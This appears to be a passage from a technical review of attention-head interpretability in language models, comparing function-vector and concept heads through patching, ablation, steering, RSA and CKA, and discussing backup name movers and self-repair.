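The patching score comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024), which introduced function vectors. Computing it requires an intact prompt, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?", and a broken version, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". The broken examples no longer illustrate antonyms, so they give little indication that the answer is "dirty". The researcher runs the model on the broken prompt, replaces one head's output with that head's average output over intact prompts, and measures how much the probability of the right answer increases. If the probability of "dirty" rises from 5% to 30%, the head's causal indirect effect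 (CIE) on that prompt is 0.25.

Let $\tilde p$ be the broken prompt, $y$ the right answer and $\bar a$ the head's average output on intact prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a, \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean of this quantity, taken first over the broken prompts $\tilde P_d$ of each dataset $d$ and then over the set $D$ of all datasets:

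$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_d} \mathrm{CIE}(a, \tilde p)$$

Each of the 21 datasets covers one concept in one format. For Qwen 2.5 72B, Opiełka and colleagues left out two datasets with abnormally high effects, but leaving them out didn't change the top five heads.

Averaging over intact prompts cancels most of what is specific to one prompt, such as the word in the question, and keeps what the prompts share, which includes the format as well as the relation. Todd and colleagues had scored heads only on open-ended English prompts, whereas Opiełka and colleagues averaged over all the formats.

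The second score, the concept score, is the Spearman correlation between a head's similarity matrix and the "same concept" matrix. A prompt's function vector is the sum of the outputs of the $K$ heads with the highest AIE, and its concept vector is the same sum for the $K$ heads with the highest concept scores. Both sums use outputs after the output projection.

### What the two vectors encode

In Llama 3.1 70B, with five heads in each sum, function vectors clustered by question type. Function vectors from the same question type were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Those for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors clustered by concept across all formats. They also clustered by question type, but more weakly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, so they still contain some information about the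 format.

Part of this contrast follows from the selection, since summing the heads with the highest concept scores will produce a vector that scores well for concepts on the same prompts. The lower score of concept vectors for question type is better evidence, because the two predicted matrices are almost uncorrelated and a high concept score doesn't force a low question-type score.

Multiple-choice questions also require the model to compare options and pick a letter. Some function-vector heads might handle only those steps, and their outputs could mask a concept representation that the other heads share across formats. To check, Opiełka and colleagues ranked the heads separately for each format and examined the three that were in the top ten every time. The outputs of these heads clustered by concept within multiple-choice prompts, but their outputs for the same concept were still nearly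 orthogonal between multiple-choice and open-ended prompts.

RSA doesn't find concept heads for every relation. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also tested "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday), and others asked for the word or letter just before or after a marker in a jumbled sequence. The best head scored 0.75 for three verbal concepts, close to the ceiling of about 0.82 for that design. For "previous" and "next", no head scored above 0.16. Yet the 70B model answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the marker questions correctly. So a model can do well on a relation in several formats even when cosine similarity reveals no single head that represents it alike in all of them.

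### How far the two lists overlap

Opiełka and colleagues counted how many heads appear in the top $K$ of both rankings. Two random lists would also share a few heads. If each method picks $K$ of $N$ heads at random, each head in the first list has a probability of $K/N$ of being in the second, so the expected overlap is

$$K \cdot \frac{K}{N} = \frac{K^2}{N}$$

Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, which gives 10,000 / 5,120, or about 2 shared heads for $K = 100$. The observed overlaps, with the chance values in brackets, are:

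| Model | Heads | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 (0.4) | 12 (2.4) | 28 (9.8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 (0.1) | 1 (0.5) | 6 (2.0) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 (0.5) | 15 (3.2) | 39 (12.8) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 (0.1) | 3 (0.5) | 13 (2.0) |

For random lists, the overlap $X$ follows a hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing without replacement. The probability of exactly $m$ shared heads is

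$$P(X = m) = \binom{K}{m}\,\binom{N-K}{K-m} \Big/ \binom{N}{K}$$

The product is the number of ways to choose a second list with $m$ heads from the first list and $K - m$ from the rest of the model, and the divisor is the number of possible second lists. Summing the probabilities of the observed overlap and every larger one gives the chance of an overlap at least that big. For Llama 3.1 70B, an overlap of at least 1 in the top 50 has a probability of 0.39, so it is unremarkable. An overlap of at least 6 in the top 100 has a probability of 0.013. In the other three models, the probability of the top-100 overlap is below one in a million.

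The two rankings are related in all four models, although Opiełka and colleagues describe the sets as largely disjoint. That description fits Llama 3.1 70B, where 94 of the top 100 heads differ, and Qwen 2.5 72B, where 87 do. It fits the smaller models only near the top of the rankings. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rankings share 4 of their top 20 heads and 39 of their top 100. Even the overlap of 4 would occur by chance only about once in 900 tries.

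The last column is hard to compare between models because 100 heads are 2% of the heads in a 70B model but 13% of those in Qwen 2.5 7B. A closer comparison uses the top 20 heads in the two small models, which are 2 to 3% of their heads, and the top 100 in the two large ones. The overlap is then 5% in Llama 8B, 6% in Llama 70B, 13% in Qwen 72B and 20% in Qwen 7B, so the model family seems to matter more than size.

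The two methods' top five heads did not overlap in any model. If both methods measured the same property, most of the five should match, so this is good evidence that they measure different properties. It isn't evidence that the lists overlap less than expected by chance, because two random lists of five heads would nearly always have none in common either.

The test also treats every head as equally likely to make either list, but both kinds of head are common in similar layers. If both top-100 lists in Llama 3.1 70B came from the same third of the layers, the overlap expected by chance would triple to 5.9, almost exactly the observed 6, so the rankings could be unrelated within those layers. Most heads also have an AIE close to zero, so the order further down the AIE ranking may reflect very small differences.

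### Steering a model with each vector

To see whether the vectors influence the model's answers, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mix three examples of one concept with two English-to-French translations, then give a new word. Without intervention, the model tends to translate it. The researchers averaged each selected head's output over 50 separate prompts for the first concept, summed the averages into a vector $v$, and added it to the residual stream $h$ at the last token of one layer:

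$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. The experimenters tried several values of $\alpha$ and several numbers of heads. The best settings used one to five heads and an $\alpha$ of 10 or 15.

One ambiguous prompt mixes antonyms with translations and ends with "salty". Llama 3.1 70B initially gives a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points, after steering with antonym vectors from each format:

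| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector had the largest effect when its format matched the prompt's. When extracted from French prompts, it promoted the beginnings of French antonyms such as "sucré" and "doux". When extracted from multiple-choice prompts, it promoted the bracket that precedes a lettered option. The concept vector promoted "sweet" in all three cases.

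The researchers chose the settings on antonym prompts, so "salty" is a favourable case. Results for other concepts varied more. Function vectors still usually had larger effects in the matching format but often lost them in other formats, while concept vectors had smaller, steadier effects. In all four models, changing the format of the source prompts also changed the next-token distribution less with concept vectors than with function vectors.

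Opiełka and colleagues tested whether the antonym concept vector is specific to English. They used a prompt that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations and ended with "vivo" (alive). A concept vector from English antonym prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms such as "muerto" (dead). Apparently the vector strengthens the antonym relation, and the rest of the prompt determines the language.

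Function vectors were less language-specific. In the larger models, vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did. Opiełka and colleagues interpret this as a general signal for a foreign language or translation.

### Prompts without examples

Concept vectors steer the model when the concept is already in the prompt and competes with another one, but they have minimal effect on prompts with no examples. In the 2025 version, function vectors led to the right answer on such prompts 58% of the time in Llama 3.1 70B and 50% in the 8B model, compared with 2% and 14% for concept vectors. The comparison partly reflects the number of heads, since the function vector in the 70B model summed 100 heads and the concept vector only three. In the 2026 experiments, both vectors used the same range of head counts, and concept vectors still had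 almost no effect without examples.

The broken prompt doesn't demonstrate the task, so patching also requires a head to supply it from outside the prompt. Both results fit the view that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one the prompt has already introduced.

### Patching from one format into another

In the main patching experiment, the intact and broken prompts had the same format. That could favour heads that depend on the format, since they would receive exactly the signal they normally write. Opiełka and colleagues therefore took average outputs from one format and patched them into broken prompts in another. For Llama 3.1 70B, they counted how many of the top five heads from each original ranking were again among the five with the largest effects:

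| Source | Broken prompt | Largest AIE | Function-vector heads | Concept-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

"English" and "French" stand for open-ended prompts. No concept-vector head appeared in any row, so the choice of a single format doesn't explain why patching missed them. The last two rows are weaker evidence, because even the strongest head had almost no effect on a multiple-choice prompt.

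The third row is surprising because function vectors from multiple-choice prompts are nearly orthogonal to those from open-ended prompts, yet patching in a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right open-ended answer by 23 percentage points. That output must therefore carry something useful in both formats, which could be the relation itself or a more general signal to follow the examples. Patching in the average output for a different concept would help distinguish these two possibilities.

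### Two explanations

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations for why a model would have concept heads that patching doesn't find. One is that concept heads detect the relation and function-vector heads then apply it. They relate this to research on model features. Some features are active whenever a text mentions capital cities, and others only just before the model names one.

Alternatively, concept heads may form a backup circuit, a redundant set of components that doesn't interact with the function-vector heads. Both kinds of head are in similar layers, so they may work in parallel rather than in sequence. Opiełka and colleagues also cite *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), which extends function vectors from examples to other kinds of task prompt. They say it shows that different prompting methods produce different causal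 representations of a task, so a model may well have several separate mechanisms for one task.

The steering and patching experiments cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because both kinds of experiment add a signal. The obvious next step is to remove concept heads from a model that is working normally.

### Removing heads in 17 models

Pinier and colleagues did this for a different task, the eight symbol patterns described earlier. They used 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, and ranked every head in each model by patching, by concept RSA, and by similarity to human EEG recordings.

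For the patching score, they broke the prompts by replacing the first part of each sequence with random symbols, then estimated how much each head's average output would restore the right answer. Patching heads one at a time takes thousands of runs per prompt in a large model. Instead, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the heads at once from the gradient, the rate at which the answer's probability changes as a head's output changes. If $\tilde a$ is the head's output on the broken prompt,

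$$\mathrm{CIE}(a, \tilde p) \approx (\bar a - \tilde a) \cdot \nabla_a P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

These estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the effects of real patching in Llama 3.1 70B, and the two methods shared 95% of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, so the approximation is reliable for finding the strongest heads but not for ranking all of them.

The EEG score compares a head with activity at 17 electrodes at the front of the scalp during the 600 milliseconds after people began looking at a symbol. It is based on only 28 pairs of patterns.

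The EEG score was almost unrelated to the patching score in every model, with an average rank correlation of 0.02. Its correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model. A head's resemblance to the brain data therefore doesn't consistently indicate that it represents the pattern across formats.

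The researchers then set heads to zero in the order of each ranking, at every token, and measured accuracy on 200 multiple-choice questions in English. For comparison, they removed the same numbers of heads in five random orders. The table gives the largest average loss beyond that of random removal, and the number of models in which the ranking did more damage than random removal over the first 30% of heads:

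| Ranking | Peak extra loss | Heads removed at the peak | Models with extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 42.6 points | 12.5% | 17 of 17 |
| Concept RSA | 20.7 points | 19.5% | 17 of 17 |
| EEG similarity | 12.8 points | 24.5% | 15 of 17 |

The difference is especially clear in Llama 3.1 70B. Removing the top 125 heads by patching score lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing heads by EEG score lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

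### Repetition heads and the pattern they don't supply

Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 heads with the highest EEG scores in Llama 3.1 70B by attention pattern and found two large groups. Repetition heads attend to repeated symbols, such as the As in AAABAAA, and novelty heads attend to the symbol that appears only once. In all 17 models, novelty heads attended more to the positions that people looked at longer, after a correction for general preferences for certain positions. But removing the heads that most closely matched the novelty profile usually did less damage than removing random heads.

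In Llama 3.1 70B, heads that closely matched the repetition profile also tended to have high concept scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Many were in the same layers as the concept heads or slightly earlier ones, so they might have supplied the information that concept heads represent. Pinier and colleagues tested this by removing the 130 heads closest to the repetition profile and recording the outputs of 73 concept heads in later layers.

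Removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 65.0%, but the concept heads' representation didn't deteriorate. The average correlation between a head's similarity matrices for multiple-choice and open-ended items rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43. A classifier also still identified the pattern from the concept heads' outputs every time, but this is weak evidence because it scored 100% after every other removal the researchers tried. The similarity measure could detect smaller changes, and it gave no sign that concept heads depend on repetition heads.

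In the control conditions, removing random sets of only 25 heads, from the same layers but with neither attention profile, reduced the log-probability of the right answer by more than removing the 130 repetition heads did (0.090 compared with 0.059). The reduction per head was about eight times as large. Removing 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers lowered accuracy by 15 points, although removing the 800 heads with the strongest novelty profile, regardless of layer, lowered it by only 8.

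A head's layer therefore strongly affects how much its removal matters. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that the random orders in the 17-model comparison didn't match the layers of the ranked heads. This makes the 20.7 points for concept heads harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1 70B, the 150 heads with the highest concept scores are all in layers 22 to 39 of 80, and some of the extra loss may come from removing so many heads in that part of the network.

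### Restoring one head and removing many

Concept heads had no visible patching effect in the experiments by Opiełka and colleagues, but the model's accuracy fell when Pinier and colleagues ablated them. These results are compatible because patching and ablation test different properties of a head. Yang and colleagues treat patching as evidence that heads are sufficient to change the answer and ablation as evidence that they are necessary, and a head can be necessary without being sufficient.

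A simple formula illustrates this. Let $e$ be 1 if the function-vector heads carry out the task and 0 if they don't, let $c$ be 1 if the concept heads represent the relation, and suppose the probability of the right answer is

$$P = \frac{e(1 + c)}{2}$$

| Condition | $e$ | $c$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken prompt, function-vector heads restored | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Broken prompt, concept heads restored | 0 | 1 | 0 |
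| Intact prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Intact prompt, concept heads removed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Intact prompt, function-vector heads removed | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the formula, patching would find only the function-vector heads, while ablation would find both kinds and show a smaller loss for the concept heads. Opiełka and colleagues' patching results match the first prediction, and Pinier and colleagues' ablation results match the second. The formula also fits the steering results, in which concept vectors strengthened a task already in the prompt but couldn't start one.

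A pure backup circuit should behave the opposite way. If either kind of head were enough for the right answer, restoring the concept heads would repair a broken prompt, and removing them would do no harm on an intact one. Together, the two studies therefore favour detection followed by execution. But a method that patches single heads could still miss a backup that needs many heads at once.

This comparison also involves different tasks. Concept heads for antonyms and plurals may differ from those for patterns such as AAABAAA, and completing a pattern may depend more on an abstract representation than finding an antonym does. The peak loss for concept heads came after removing 19.5% of all heads, which would be about 1,000 in Llama 3.1 70B, whereas the concept vectors in the steering experiments used at most five. The top 19.5% of the concept ranking may also include many heads with real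 patching effects, judging by the overlap table.

An experiment on a single task would be more decisive. A researcher could remove the top few concept heads while the model answers ordinary antonym questions, and compare the resulting loss with the loss from removing other heads in the same layers.

### Invariant to words but not to format

The two sets of findings also seem to conflict on function-vector heads. Yang and colleagues found that these are essentially the same as symbolic induction heads, whose outputs represent an abstract variable in much the same way even when all the words change. Opiełka and colleagues found that function-vector heads produce almost unrelated outputs for the same concept when the format changes.

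The difference comes from what varies within each set of prompts. All the prompts in the abstract-rule task have the same format, so any part of a head's output that reflects the format is present for every prompt. This shared part makes all the outputs more alike, but a correlation between similarity matrices depends only on which pairs are more alike than others.

Suppose a head's output is the sum of a format component of length 3 and a concept component of length 1, and that the components for different formats and different concepts are all perpendicular. The squared length of each output is 9 + 1 = 10, so the cosines are:

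| | Same concept | Different concept |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Different format | 0.1 | 0.0 |

In an experiment with one format, only the first row exists. Pairs with the same concept always have the higher cosine, so the head gets a perfect RSA score for concepts. In an experiment with several formats, the same head's outputs cluster by format, with a cosine of 0.9 within a format and 0.1 for the same concept in two formats. These values resemble those Opiełka and colleagues found for function vectors.

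This imaginary head has a concept component that is identical in every format. A cosine near zero therefore doesn't rule out a shared representation of the concept, although Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function-vector heads have none that is linearly accessible across formats. If a small shared component exists, it would explain why averages from multiple-choice prompts could restore open-ended answers. Researchers could test for it by training a linear decoder on the heads' outputs for open-ended prompts and testing it on their outputs for multiple-choice ones.

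*Steerable but Not Decodable* gives another reason to be cautious about what simple measures can find in a function vector, which it defines as an average difference between activations. Across 12 tasks, six models and 4,032 pairs of prompt templates, adding such a vector often steered the model successfully even when the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as if they were the final ones, couldn't recover the right answer at any layer.

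The same heads can contribute to a task in more than one prompt format, even when the vectors they write mostly reflect the format. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads by patching on open-ended prompts, and this ranking also identified the heads whose removal most reduced performance on multiple-choice questions.

It is unclear how much the heads in these results overlap. Yang and colleagues identified function-vector heads using ABA and ABB prompts, while Opiełka and colleagues used relations between words. Scoring a single model's heads on both tasks would measure this overlap. Rewriting the ABA and ABB prompts as multiple-choice questions would then show whether the heads represent the variable as consistently across formats as they do across words.

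## Finding heads that carry the same information

So far, we have compared a head's similarity matrix with a prediction. A researcher can also compare the matrices of two heads, which requires no hypothesis about what either head encodes. If the matrices match, the two heads make the same distinctions among the prompts.

### Comparing every pair of heads

The researcher runs the model on one set of prompts, builds a similarity matrix for each head, and correlates the entries below the diagonal for every pair of heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs. The correlations form a table with one row and one column per head, which a clustering algorithm can use to sort the heads into groups.

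Average-linkage clustering is a common choice, and Pinier and colleagues used it to group heads by attention pattern. The distance between two heads is $1 - r$, where $r$ is their correlation. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance, and Pinier and colleagues stopped merging at a distance of 0.50.

Heads in the same group can still differ a lot. Suppose heads A and B correlate at 0.9, A and C at 0.7, and B and C at 0.4. A and B merge first. C then joins them at an average distance of (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45, even though it correlates with B at only 0.4. The lowest correlation within each group is therefore worth reporting.

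### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a popular alternative to correlating the matrices. Let $X$ hold one head's outputs for $n$ prompts, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the other head's. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ contain the dot products for every pair of prompts. With $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts averages, the formula in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) is

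$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

The trace is the sum of the products of matching entries in the centred matrices $HKH$ and $HLH$. Every row of a centred matrix sums to zero, so CKA equals the Pearson correlation between the two centred matrices over all their entries. CKA is therefore a form of RSA in which the researcher subtracts each head's average output, uses dot products instead of cosines, and keeps the diagonal.

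CKA compares outputs by their dot products, which gives outputs with large norms more weight. It also keeps the diagonal of the similarity matrix, which can make unrelated heads look alike because every output has a large dot product with itself. For two heads with independent random outputs of $d$ numbers each on $n$ prompts, CKA is about $d/(d+n)$. With $d = 128$, that is 0.56 for 100 prompts and still 0.11 for 1,050. RSA on the same outputs would give roughly zero because it leaves out the diagonal.

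CKA takes little compute, however. If $X$ and $Y$ are centred, the trace equals the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$. For heads of width 128, this matrix is only 128 × 128, regardless of the number of prompts.

### How the prompts decide which heads look alike

Two heads could fit the rival hypotheses of the first worked example, with one writing the word that followed a name and the other writing that word's position. If "opened" always came early and "sang" always came late, the heads would have identical similarity matrices and be put in the same cluster. With the four crossed prompts, which put each word in both positions, the matrices for ideal versions of the two heads correlate at −0.5.

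Similarly, function-vector heads and concept heads could look alike on prompts in a single format, where both can separate concepts, but differ when the formats vary. A cluster therefore shows only that its heads make the same distinctions among the prompts in the set.

Heads in nearby layers read almost the same residual stream, so their matrices can correlate even if the heads have no role in common. Partial correlation can help by controlling for the stream. If two heads' matrices correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with the stream's matrix, their partial correlation is only 0.22.

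### Same distinctions, different directions

Even a perfect match between matrices doesn't mean that later components receive the same signal. Suppose a residual stream is two numbers wide, and two heads write these vectors into it, after the output projection:

| Prompt | Head 1 | Head 2 | Cosine between the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 |
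| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

For each head, the similarity is 0.8 between prompts 1 and 2, 0 between prompts 1 and 3, and 0.6 between prompts 2 and 3. The two heads' similarity matrices are identical, so RSA and CKA both equal 1, but their outputs are orthogonal on every prompt because head 2's vectors are head 1's rotated by 90 degrees.

Suppose a later component reads only the second number and promotes a certain word when that number is high. It receives 0, 0.6 and 1 from head 1, and 1, 0.8 and 0 from head 2. Head 1 would promote the word most on prompt 3, and head 2 on prompt 1.

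A more extreme case is a rotation of 180 degrees, where a second head writes exactly the opposite of head 1. The two heads still have the same similarity matrix, but their outputs cancel when the model adds them.

"These heads carry the same information" can therefore mean three different things, each with its own measure:

| Claim | Measure | Heads 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| They encode the same distinctions | RSA or CKA between their similarity matrices | 1 |
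| They write in the same direction | Cosine between their outputs after the projection, prompt by prompt | 0 |
| They have the same effect on the model's output | Exchange of activations | Depends on what later components read |

To exchange activations, a researcher replaces one head's output with the other's on the same prompt and checks whether the prediction changes. The researcher also needs to compare this result with the effect of removing the head, because if the model doesn't use the head, any replacement will leave the prediction unchanged.

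A weaker test of direction is whether two heads can write to the same part of the residual stream. Each head's output projection limits what it writes to a subspace. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases for two heads' subspaces of dimension $d$, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$, divided by $d$. It ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In GPT-2 small, random subspaces of the same dimension as a head's overlap by about 64/768, or 0.08.

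In the example, both heads can write anywhere in the plane, so their overlap is 1 even though their outputs are always orthogonal. A high overlap means a later component could read both heads, but it may not get the same signal from them. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses this kind of measure to compare each head's output subspace with the query, key and value subspaces of heads in later layers, which helps find heads that communicate rather than heads that duplicate each other.

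### What researchers have compared so far

Few published papers appear to cluster individual heads by RSA or CKA of their outputs. Most comparisons use attention patterns instead. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) measured the distance between the attention distributions of every pair of heads in BERT and found that heads in the same layer often had similar distributions. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) clustered 384 heads by how far away they attend, and over 95% of them stayed in the same cluster when the procedure was repeated on limited data. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) applied CKA to attention weights, with all the heads of a layer combined.

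*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* builds a similarity matrix from each BERT head's outputs at 128 token positions. In the last layer, most heads gave similar outputs to nearby tokens, but head 8 gave similar outputs to identical tokens across the whole text. Each head's most similar pairs tended to involve one particular token, which usually differed from head to head.

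These results suggest that the heads perform different functions, but the evidence is based on summary statistics. Two heads could attend most strongly at the same distance and still link different pairs of tokens. All the attention matrices for a text have the same rows and columns, so correlating them would be a simple way to check whether two heads link the same pairs.

*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a linear regression to predict one head's activations from another's in three models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Unlike RSA, this measure depends on which head is used to predict the other. If one head encodes a word and its position while another encodes only the word, the first can predict the second perfectly, but the second can't fully predict the first. Regression can also amplify a component that is too small to affect the similarity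 matrix much.

*Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) looks for combinations of two heads' query activations that vary together across questions. The paper uses this measure because it resembles the correlations in brain-network research, and doesn't claim that it is better than CKA in general.

The most direct evidence that separately trained models can develop heads carrying the same information comes from small vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) passed the output of each of the 36 heads through a noisy channel before the output projection, and penalised the amount of information sent during training. With the strongest penalty, only one head remained active.

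Because these outputs are probability distributions rather than fixed vectors, Murphy considered measures such as CKA unsuitable and used mutual information. If $X$ is the identity of a patch and $U$ and $V$ are two heads' messages about it, the information they share is

$$I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) - I(X;U,V)$$

Suppose each head sends one bit. If both bits encode whether the patch repeats elsewhere in the image, the two messages together contain one bit, so the heads share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the bits are independent, the messages together contain two bits, so the heads share none. Murphy then scaled the result so that 1 means the heads treat all the patches identically. Like RSA, this measure ignores the direction in which a head writes.

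Three models trained from different random starting points each had a single active head, and these heads matched closely. With a weaker penalty, four heads were active. Of these, head 0 in the last layer carried much of the same information, while head 0 in the layer before carried little of it.

Murphy checked this by pasting 4, 16 or 64 copies of a patch into its image. More copies shifted the outputs of the two similar heads further, but had no systematic effect on the dissimilar one. The similarity scores therefore matched a difference in behaviour. But there were few strong matches between the four active heads and the fourteen in a model with a still weaker penalty, so the clear correspondence may depend on severe limits on communication.

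Clusters also need a causal test. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that focused their attention sharply on the same inputs, then ablated the most promising group in each test. In OLMo 1B, a small open model, removing a group of five heads raised the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random heads in the same layer. But the model was right only 1% of the time on this test even before the ablation, so we can learn little from this result about a working skill. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, removing a group with a statistically clear pattern improved predictions.

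### Name movers and their backups

The best-known heads with a shared role are in the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The earlier prompt about Matthew and Robert, which the model should complete with "Matthew", is an example of this task. Wang and colleagues described the circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022, and Merullo and colleagues reproduced it in GPT2-Medium.

Some heads detect that a name is repeated. Inhibition heads use this information to make later heads attend less to that name. Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. GPT-2 small has three main name movers and eight backup name movers, which contribute more when the main ones are removed.

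Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group directly adds to the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Margin | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Removing the name movers took away a contribution of 2.52, but the margin fell by only 0.28. Removing the backups alone lowered it by 0.30, and removing both groups lowered it by 1.30. Someone who ablated either group by itself would greatly underestimate its importance.

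The table also shows that the backups supply only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while that of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17. Those 133 include negative name movers, which lower the scores of the names they attend to. This effect weakens once the name movers are gone, so a head can help restore the margin just by lowering the right answer's score less.

RSA could also fail to distinguish negative name movers from name movers. A head that copies a name and one that writes the same name with the opposite sign could have identical similarity matrices, as in the 180-degree example. Only a direct comparison of their outputs would reveal the difference.

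### Can similarity find a backup?

If backup heads carry the same information as name movers, comparing heads in the intact model might identify the backups without ablation. Gong and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by ranking heads by how closely the lengths of their output vectors varied with those of the name movers. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 93% of the time.

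Much of this success came from depth, because all eight backups are in the last three layers. Among the heads in those layers, the figure fell to 78%. The top eight heads were also poor substitutes for the real backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the top eight together with the name movers, the margin differed by 1.79 on average from the margin after removing the real backups. For eight random heads, the average difference was 1.24.

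Their own method measures how much a head's importance grows after the name movers have gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed, given } S \text{ removed}) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed})$$

Here $S$ is the set of name movers and $\mathcal{E}$ is how much the model's output distribution changes. This score ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, and 91% of the time within the last three layers. Removing the eight highest-scoring heads also came closer to the effect of removing the real backups, with an average difference of 0.99.

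This result doesn't rule out using a similarity matrix to find backups, because output length is a crude summary of a head's output. Cosine similarity ignores length, and a backup whose output is small in the intact model could still distinguish between inputs in the same way as a name mover. Running RSA on the name movers, the backups and the other late heads would test this.

### Explaining self-repair

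Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in whole layers, where ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate. This occurs even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might otherwise explain the compensation.

Part of the effect can come from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 10%, dividing by the smaller size makes every remaining contribution 11% larger. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) shows this with a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only the normalisation could respond to the head's removal. Rescaling explains little of the IOI backups' behaviour, though. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the backups' importance still grew by about 80% as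 much.

Researchers also disagree about whether backup heads switch on at all. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the name movers fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a compensating component responds to the missing signal the same way before and after the ablation, and that ablation only makes the response visible.

Their main experiments asked four models whether statements were true or false. They varied the activation of the one or two neurons that contributed most to the answer, which they call the core. At a dose of $\lambda = 1$ these neurons had their normal value, at −1 they had the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at 0 they were halfway between. The contribution of a later component $r$ then followed a straight line:

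$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 1 and $\gamma_r$ is −1.5. In the intact model, the component contributes −0.5, which counts slightly against the answer. At $\lambda = 0$ it contributes 1. Someone who compared only these two states might think the component had started to compensate for the loss of the core, although its response to the core never changed.

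Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted results at intermediate doses reasonably well. Most of this evidence concerns neurons and other small components in the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads in the IOI circuit. Seven of these followed a line, all with negative slopes.

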